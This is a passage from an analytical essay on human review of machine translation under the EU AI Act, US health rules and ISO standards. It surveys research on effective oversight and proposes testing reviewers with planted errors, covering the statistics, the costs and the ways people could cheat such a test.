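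Evidence on compliance is just as thin. Dynamic Language, a translation vendor, writes that most organisations can't tell from their records which translations a person reviewed. The claim is plausible, but the company sells services to help with this problem.

### A review or a label

Article 50(4) of the AI Act is already in force, unlike the Act's human oversight rules for high-risk systems. Since 2 August 2026, anyone who uses AI professionally to generate or manipulate text has to disclose this if the text is published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission published its final guidance, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), on 20 July.

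The European Commission (2026) interprets public interest broadly, to include politics, public health, consumer safety and any economic, scientific or cultural development that people might debate. The rule does not cover novels, internal company documents, or advertisements that make no claims about matters such as health or safety. It also does not cover instructions for a single patient, because they are not published, but it would probably cover a hospital's web page about a disease.

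A publisher can leave out the label if a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing the text and the text has undergone human review or editorial control. The guidelines give the example of an AI-supported translation of a human-written article, which needs no label if a person has reviewed the translation.

The Commission defines human review as a "deliberate examination of the substance" by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. Reviewers must at least check the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor has the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses it. Spell-checking doesn't count, and neither does automated review, quick approval or an editorial policy that isn't applied in practice.

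The Commission's guidelines rule out cursory approval, while neither the HHS clause nor ISO's definitions describe a review that fails to qualify. But some of the Commission's examples are looser than its definition. One is an AI-generated public safety warning that an official approves before it goes out. If the official approves it in ten seconds because a storm is coming, that looks a lot like cursory approval.

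Under the guidelines, the exception no longer applies if an AI system makes a substantive change to the text after an editor has signed it off. For example, if a news site had a person check a French translation and then let a program shorten it to fit a phone screen, it would have to review the short version too, or label it.

Either a company or an individual can hold editorial responsibility. Under the guidelines, the public should be able to find out who holds it and how to contact them. The responsible party must also have ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, which makes it harder to shift the blame to a freelance post-editor. Dividing the work can still cause problems, because if an agency runs the translation engine and a newspaper publishes the result, the agency may be the deployer while the newspaper has editorial responsibility. The law firm Stephenson Harwood advises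 companies to review their contracts with agencies, journalists and distributors so that whoever makes the decisions also has the labelling duty.

### What a publisher has to keep on file

A voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, gives publishers a way to show that they comply. The European Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that it is adequate for this purpose. In the code, "will" marks measures that are mandatory for signatories, much as "shall" marks requirements in ISO standards.

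According to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, an article in the media law newsletter IRIS, signatories must maintain appropriate policies for human review or editorial control before publication and ensure that somebody holds editorial responsibility. Media companies can rely on their existing procedures. The code itself (European Commission, 2026) also requires signatories to document internally how they disclose AI content, in proportion to their size. This documentation may include a general description and some real examples.

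A policy and a few examples show that a publisher has a system, but not that a person examined a particular article. A policy alone is not enough under the guidelines, so a careful publisher would also keep the reviewer's name, the approved version and a note of which facts the reviewer checked.

A publisher can also stay outside the code, but under the guidelines it should then explain its own measures, for example by comparing them with the code's. The guidelines also let publishers cite relevant professional standards, which might include ISO 18587. A certificate would help show that a qualified post-editor had checked a translation, but the publisher would still have to show that someone had checked the facts, which is not part of a post-editor's job.

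### Two laws, two kinds of reviewer

The table compares the two laws with the post-editing standard now in force.

| | Section 1557 | Article 50(4) | ISO 18587 (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which texts? | Machine translations in health care that are critical, complex or need to be accurate | Published AI text on matters of public interest | Machine translations for which a TSP claims conformity |
| Who may review? | A translator proficient in both languages | People with relevant subject knowledge and professional judgement | A post-editor with a degree, experience or both |
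| What must they do? | "Review" the translation | Examine the substance and check the facts | Check the output's accuracy and correct it |
| What if nobody does? | The provider has broken the rule | The publisher must label the text | The TSP can't claim conformity |

Who may review a text affects which errors get caught. Suppose a health website machine-translates a German article about a medicine, and "every 8 hours" becomes "every 6 hours". A pharmacist who reads no German could be a suitable reviewer under the Commission's guidelines, and would find the mistake by looking up the dose. A translator could find it by comparing the two texts, without knowing anything about the medicine.

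Suppose the German article has the wrong dose. The translator would see two matching numbers and approve them, but the pharmacist would still notice the error. If the machine instead drops a "not" from a patient's account of their symptoms, the pharmacist may have nothing to check it against, and only someone who reads the German is likely to catch it. ISO 17100 would count the pharmacist's reading only as monolingual review.

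### The incentive to pretend

A hospital that can't afford a translator can't lawfully use machine translation for critical documents, whereas a publisher that can't afford a reviewer can label its text instead of faking the review. This honest alternative is the main advantage of rewarding review over requiring it.

The advantage shrinks if the label has significant drawbacks. Under the code, the label is a small icon with the letters "AI", which can go near the headline. It could mislead readers of translated journalism, who may conclude that a machine did the reporting when it only did the translation. The code encourages publishers to say whether AI generated the text or only modified it, but doesn't require this.

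A news site that publishes 40 machine-translated articles a day, each 600 words long, would pay €1,440 a day for post-editing at the Belgian average of 6 cents a word. Paying someone €33 an hour to spend five minutes on each article, fixing only the grammar, would cost about €110 a day. The guidelines don't accept that as a review, but if the site claimed it was one, it would save €1,330 a day, or about €330,000 over 250 working days.

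The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. If the news site has a turnover of €4 million, the maximum fine is €120,000, well below what it saves in a year by faking the review. It could save even more by labelling everything and skipping the review, so the temptation to fake depends on how many readers it expects to lose because of the label.

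A fake review also does more damage under this kind of rule, because readers lose both the review and the label that would have warned them to be careful. And readers can't tell from a missing label whether a person wrote the article, reviewed it or just ran a spellchecker.

For the Armenian patient, a label would be a poor substitute for review. A warning that a machine translated the instructions helps someone who can compare them with the English or look up the dose elsewhere. A patient who can't do either has to follow the instructions or ignore them. Requiring review makes more sense where readers can't check the text themselves, while letting the publisher choose between review and a label is reasonable for a newspaper whose readers have other sources.

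### How could an inspector tell?

Article 50(4) is easier to enforce in one respect, because the text it covers is public. The original article is often public too, so anyone who reads both languages can compare the two, and anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the national authority. A discharge sheet, by contrast, goes to one patient, who usually can't read the English version.

But an error such as a wrong number in an unlabelled article is weak evidence that nobody reviewed it, because professional post-editors often miss serious errors. The machine may also have got everything right, so a lack of errors doesn't prove that somebody reviewed the article.

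Timestamps are more informative. If one editor approved all 40 articles within ten minutes, even someone who doesn't read French can tell that this was not a deliberate examination of their substance. But an editor who leaves each article open for half an hour while doing something else would produce a log that looks like careful review.

Inspectors may not check individual articles, because the Commission says authorities will focus on whether publishers that sign the code have carried out its measures. HHS must consider how effective a hospital's written language access procedures are and give substantial weight to the importance of the communication in question, which should direct its attention to the most important documents. To find out whether the translator had really reviewed one of them, HHS would want to compare the raw machine output with the version the patient received, but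 the review clause doesn't require the hospital to keep the raw output.

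## Can a mandate test whether review works?

A mandate can test review by requiring someone to plant known errors in a text and count how many the reviewer finds. A reviewer who finds 29 out of 29 planted errors has shown, with 95 percent confidence, that they catch at least 90 percent of similar errors. Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight but doesn't require such a test.

### What makes oversight meaningful?

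Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference. A recruiter whose overrides the company ignores by default has only a "pseudo-option".
- Epistemic access is knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a remedy. The asylum caseworker who can't read French lacks it.
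- Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive. A job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander takes it away.
- Fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly.

A post-editor with the German and English texts on screen can change the translation and can usually tell whether it is right. But after 900 good sentences, it is doubtful that they can still make themselves read carefully, and being paid by the word gives them a reason to skim.

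Sterz and colleagues also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. An overseer who lacks one of them is therefore both a poor safeguard and the wrong person to blame, which is the situation Elish describes. Overseers in an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026) seem to have felt this, since those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally linked to a drone crash than those who had one.

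Sterz and colleagues treat competence, like training, a well-designed job and enough time, as something that makes the four conditions more likely to hold, rather than as a condition itself. The translation standards mostly check competence, through diplomas and years of service, and leave the conditions to the employer.

All four conditions are matters of degree, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, focuses more on results. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions, and effective oversight as involvement with a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Under those definitions, we can tell whether oversight is meaningful only by comparing outcomes with and without it.

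The EDPS gives examples of oversight that existed only on paper. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisors could override it, but they were overworked, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were formally responsible for reviewing automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but many sent the notices out without a proper review because their targets rewarded volume. The Australian staff had the power and knowledge to stop a wrong notice, so the failing was in their intentions, which management had largely shaped.

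### Green's case against oversight policies

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm even when everybody complies. Green surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict fully automated decisions, while others require that officials keep their discretion. Green finds two flaws in these policies.

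Mandates for human review assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests that they can't. That assumption also lets an agency adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm without fixing it or defending it on its merits, because a person is supposed to catch the errors. The public gets a false sense of security, and when the algorithm does harm, the blame shifts to the operator.

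Suppose a hospital will hand out machine translations only if a translator has skimmed them. If the translator misses half of the wrong doses, some patients will receive a wrong dose only because the hospital had a review process.

Green wants institutions to oversee algorithms instead. Before adopting one, an agency would have to justify using it and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the agency's case. This has not become the usual approach. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes keeping a human in the loop as the default safeguard in current US proposals for AI in government.

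Sterz and colleagues give the partial reply that the evidence is mixed. Operators have caught automated systems' errors in several studies, and researchers now know more about what helps. In one promising design, the machine produces a set of answers that contains the correct one with a guaranteed probability. The machine acts alone if the set has only one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. On some tasks, people were more accurate when they could choose only from the set.

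Another reply is that accuracy is not the only reason to involve people. *Better together* (2025) calls human involvement a normative and political choice, which a society might make even if machines could do all the overseeing. That is a good reason to have a person decide an asylum case, but it doesn't show that the person will notice a wrong date. A government that keeps people involved for dignity or legitimacy shouldn't present their involvement as a safety measure.

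Green's second flaw also depends on what would happen without the review. If the hospital would otherwise give patients nothing, review makes the machine's errors possible. But patients also come to harm when they get no instructions they can read, so that harm has to be weighed against the harm from errors. A retailer that would publish its product descriptions unreviewed anyway gains from a post-editor who catches half of the serious errors, as long as the post-editor doesn't add too many new ones.

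Green would accept oversight that evidence supports, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the AI Act, likewise argues for using human monitors only where they have proven effective in the specific case. Applying either position requires a way to test whether oversight works.

### Professionals who ignored a discriminatory AI, but not enough

In one of the larger experiments on this question, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

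First, 528 members of the public added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could keep or return borrowed money. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of these people and chose one from each pair to hire or to lend to. They earned more if the person they chose had added well or had returned more money.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account and strongly favoured men. The rest saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that used neither. The researchers told participants which kind they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

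Participants picked the AI's preferred candidate only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance, even when the AI rated that candidate much higher. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI, so the researchers concluded that the problem was algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

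Yet the generic AI influenced the results. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians. So the overseers rejected much useful advice but did not stop the discrimination. Making them aware of automation bias, as Article 14 requires, would have addressed the wrong problem.

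One objection is that the experiment paid people to pick good performers, not to be fair. Sterz and colleagues call this a role conflict, and it exists in real companies too. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. Still, choosing strangers for a few euros is different from hiring a colleague, and the result might change in a firm that rewarded fairness.

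Other experiments suggest the opposite. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. This counts against rules that treat years of experience as a qualification for checking a machine. In research described in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026), people accepted most of the biased advice they got, whereas the Italian and German professionals followed barely half.

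These studies used different tasks, incentives and displays, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. But given their results, it is hard to predict how a particular company's overseers will behave, or even whether they will trust the machine too much or too little.

### Checklists and experiments

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect compliance tests to fall somewhere between a checklist and an experiment.

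An auditor with a checklist would confirm, for example, that the overseers have been trained and told about automation bias, and that the system has a stop button. This is quick and cheap, but a company can satisfy every item while its overseers miss most of the errors. No list is ever complete, either. It might also need to include the overseers' skills or the maximum length of a shift. Langer and colleagues add that it is unclear how often an auditor should repeat the check.

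In an experiment, overseers would work with the system for a set time while researchers recorded whether they detected bad outputs and overrode them correctly. This would measure what the law is supposed to achieve. But running the experiment requires expertise in psychology or human-computer interaction, and the result may hold only for that system and those overseers, so a software update or a new recruit could make it out of date. Reliable conclusions often need several studies, which a small company can't afford.

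Both methods work poorly where there is no agreed right answer, as with fairness, and where the law refers to a state of mind, such as awareness of bias. Langer and colleagues warn that without testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always explain afterwards why its approach was the best possible.

They suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist doesn't give a clear enough result. But checklists usually do give a clear result, and they can do so even when the review has missed an error. The file on the leaflet with the wrong dose, for example, was in perfect order. It would be better to choose the method by how much harm an error could do, so that patient leaflets would need an experiment and product descriptions only a checklist.

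The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece from when the Act was still a proposal, called for randomised controlled trials as part of the conformity assessment of high-risk systems, to find out whether and how human oversight can succeed. It argued that if oversight could not prevent a system's biases, nobody should deploy the system in that form. The adopted Act contains no such requirement. Unlike a count of caught errors, a trial also reveals the damage overseers do by overriding correct outputs.

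The rate at which overseers agree with a machine doesn't, by itself, show whether their review works. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases. That rate could reflect rubber-stamping, but a perfect officer would also agree 95 percent of the time if the system were right in 95 of 100 cases. An officer who overrode five of those cases at random would have the same agreement rate, but would correct an average of only 0.25 errors while overturning nearly five correct assessments. To tell the two officers apart, an auditor has to know which outputs were wrong.

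### The draft European standard

prEN 18229-3, the draft European harmonised standard on human oversight, could settle some of this. DIN published it in Germany on 7 August 2026, and the German public enquiry closed on 7 October. DIN's notice lists no later stage. According to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, which invited comments on the draft in Britain, the standard is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

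The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) covers several of the problems in the experiments, with headings on the time available to react, overload and conflict, reviewing who does the overseeing, and "Testing for automation bias". It divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring.

These headings give only the subject of each clause, so the clause on testing could require a provider to run an experiment with real overseers, or only to consider running one. It shares a page with the clause on awareness of automation bias and the start of the next topic, so it can't describe a test in much detail.

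The headings on reviewers' independence and competence are both in the section on remote biometric identification, where the Act already requires two people to confirm a match. The general part has no heading on reviewers' competence, although the headings on training material and designated persons might partly cover it.

The oversight draft may be published next. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up their delayed AI standards. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that gets a positive result in the public enquiry can now skip the formal vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version. If this applies to the oversight draft, anyone who used the enquiry to ask for a stricter test of automation bias may have to wait for a second edition.

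Once the standard is published, the EU would still have to cite it in the Official Journal, as it did with the quality management standard EN 18286 in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The process has also drawn criticism for its secrecy, and on 27 November the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to develop AI standards more transparently (European Ombudsman, 2026).

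### Twenty-nine planted errors

A tester can check translation review without waiting for the standard. The tester takes a correct translation, changes an 8 to a 6 and removes a "not", and gives it to a reviewer along with the source.

Suppose the reviewer catches 90 percent of such errors. The chance of catching both of two errors is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, and the chance of catching all of *n* errors is 0.9 to the power of *n*. That is 5.2 percent for 28 errors and 4.7 percent for 29. A reviewer who catches 90 percent or fewer would therefore get a perfect score on 29 errors less than one time in 20, which is what 95 percent confidence usually means.

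The test is hard on good reviewers, because a single lapse fails them. Allowing some misses makes it fairer but requires more planted errors:

| Planted errors | Misses allowed | Passes if they catch 90% | Passes if they catch 95% | Passes if they catch 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 5% | 23% | 75% |
| 46 | 1 | 5% | 32% | 92% |
| 61 | 2 | 5% | 41% | 98% |
| 200 | 12 | 3% | 80% | Almost 100% |

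A reviewer who catches 95 percent of errors will miss at least one of 29, and so fail the test, more than three times out of four. Far fewer errors are enough to expose a bad reviewer. The professionals who post-edited without highlights fixed 44 percent of the serious errors planted in their texts. A reviewer with that catch rate has less than a 2 percent chance of finding all of the first five.

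The calculation assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to catch each planted error, or at least that the errors are a fair sample of those that matter. That is a strong assumption, since those translators all missed the same three acronyms. Finding 29 wrong numbers doesn't show that a reviewer would catch errors in acronyms. A client who wants the same assurance for five types of error needs 29 planted errors of each type, or 145 in total.

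Still, a mandate could accept the test result in place of credentials from people like the nurse who translates health leaflets. A regulator could also test a whole company by planting errors before the post-editor starts and counting how many remain in the delivered text. The company could then choose whether to use two readers, a program that compares digits, or one reader with plenty of time.

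### Rare errors make the test expensive

People miss more errors when errors are rare, so a realistic test has to keep them rare. If one sentence in 200 contains a planted error, a test with 29 errors needs 5,800 sentences. At 20 words per sentence and the Belgian rate of 6 cents a word, the reading alone costs €6,960. Planting an error in every twentieth sentence cuts that to €696, but it also constantly reminds the reviewer that the text is unreliable, so a reviewer who passes this test might still fail one with rarer errors.

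Airports avoid this problem with Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS describes. It inserts images of fictional threats into X-ray screening at unpredictable intervals. The test takes place during screeners' ordinary work, so there is no extra screening to pay for. Screeners learn immediately whether they caught the threat, so the test also trains them.

A translation company could test its post-editors through its CAT tool. The software would insert errors into a few sentences in ordinary jobs, record whether the post-editor noticed them, and show the post-editor the result at the end of the job. Most of the extra work would be preparing the errors and judging the corrections.

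An important difference is that a fictional gun on a screen can't get onto the plane, whereas a wrong dose planted in a real leaflet remains a danger until somebody removes it. The software could restore any altered sentence that the post-editor left unchanged. If the post-editor rewrote the sentence but kept the wrong number, a person would have to fix it. For texts in which errors are dangerous, it would be safer to plant them in finished leaflets from old jobs, mix those leaflets into the day's work and never deliver them.

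Planting errors probably also raises the catch rate it is meant to measure, because post-editors who know that any sentence might be a test will read more carefully. This benefits the client, as long as the company keeps planting errors after it gets its certificate.

### Choosing errors that people would really miss

The company's own records of what its post-editors have corrected are a source of realistic errors, but a test built only from them would be too easy because they omit the errors the post-editors missed. A better collection would include errors that a second linguist or an unhappy client found after delivery.

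Errors from older translation systems can make a test misleading too. A model from 2026 may rarely miscopy a number but occasionally leave out a condition in a long sentence. Whoever runs the test has to update the errors when the translation system changes, which is the retesting problem Langer and colleagues describe.

In other fields, the test works only where someone can construct a clearly wrong output. For the hiring software, a tester could make the system read ten years' experience as one year and see whether the recruiter, who has the whole application, notices that the score is too low. But the tester can't plant an unfair shortlist this way if experts disagree about what a fair one would be.

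### How people could cheat

A reviewer could catch every planted error by rewriting every sentence, so the test has to count harmful changes to correct sentences as well. That would also identify honest post-editors who add errors, as those in the French experiment did.

Some post-editors could also run the source text through the same engine again and compare the two outputs. Any sentence that differed would probably contain a planted error. This would be harder if the engine's output varied from one run to the next, or if the test included some of the engine's own errors.

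The company has more opportunities to manipulate the test than the reviewer does. If it runs the test itself, it can choose easy errors, enter only its best reviewers, or repeat the test until someone passes. A reviewer who catches 90 percent of errors has a 5 percent chance of passing the 29-error test once, but a 38 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The rules would have to limit retakes and require the company to report every attempt.

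An outside body should choose the errors and the people who take the test, and the company being tested shouldn't choose that body. A regulator could assign the body at random and pay it from a central fund, as the researchers did with the pollution auditors in Gujarat. This would add cost and bureaucracy. It would be absurd for a freelancer who translates brochures, and even for patient leaflets a regulator might start by testing a few companies at random each year.

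A catch rate can also easily become a bad target. If post-editors earn a bonus for finding planted errors in numbers, they will check the numbers and have less time to look for a missing "not".

### Measuring the text the client receives

Even an accurate catch rate doesn't show how many errors reach readers, because that number also depends on how many the machine makes. An outcome-based mandate could instead limit the errors in the delivered text, and ISO 5060, the guidance on evaluating translations, describes a way to count them.

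Under ISO 5060, an evaluator compares the translation with its source, classifies each error by type and severity, and assigns penalty points. The points add up to an error score, which the client can compare with a threshold. The method applies to human translation, post-edited text and raw machine output, so scoring a text before and after post-editing could also show whether the editing improved it.

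The score depends heavily on how errors are weighted. Suppose a client gives 1 point for a minor error and 25 for a critical one. A 3,000-word leaflet with six minor errors scores 2 points per 1,000 words, and one whose only error is a wrong dose scores 8.3. But across a batch of 100 such leaflets, a single wrong dose adds less than 0.1 points per 1,000 words. A client who limits only the average might never notice it, so the agreement should also treat any critical error as a failure.

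Rare errors are a problem here too. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one leaflet in 100 contains a critical error, an evaluator would have to check 299 randomly chosen leaflets and find none. If each leaflet has 3,000 words, this would cost about €27,000 at the Belgian revision rate of 3 cents a word. That sample is large enough only if the evaluator never misses a critical error, which is an optimistic assumption. Planting errors is cheaper because the tester doesn't have to wait for the machine to make them.

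The two methods work better together. Suppose that in one month a company's post-editors find 27 of 30 planted errors and also correct 45 real errors of the same kinds. If they caught 90 percent of the real errors too, the machine made about 50 and about 5 reached clients. An evaluator could check a sample of the delivered texts. If the sample suggests that about 15 got through, the post-editors caught only about 75 percent of the real errors, and the planted ones were too easy to find.

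Since ISO 5060 is only guidance, a contract or a law would have to adopt its method and add the threshold, the sample size and the rule on critical errors. A buyer of patient leaflets could do this without waiting for either translation standard or for prEN 18229-3.
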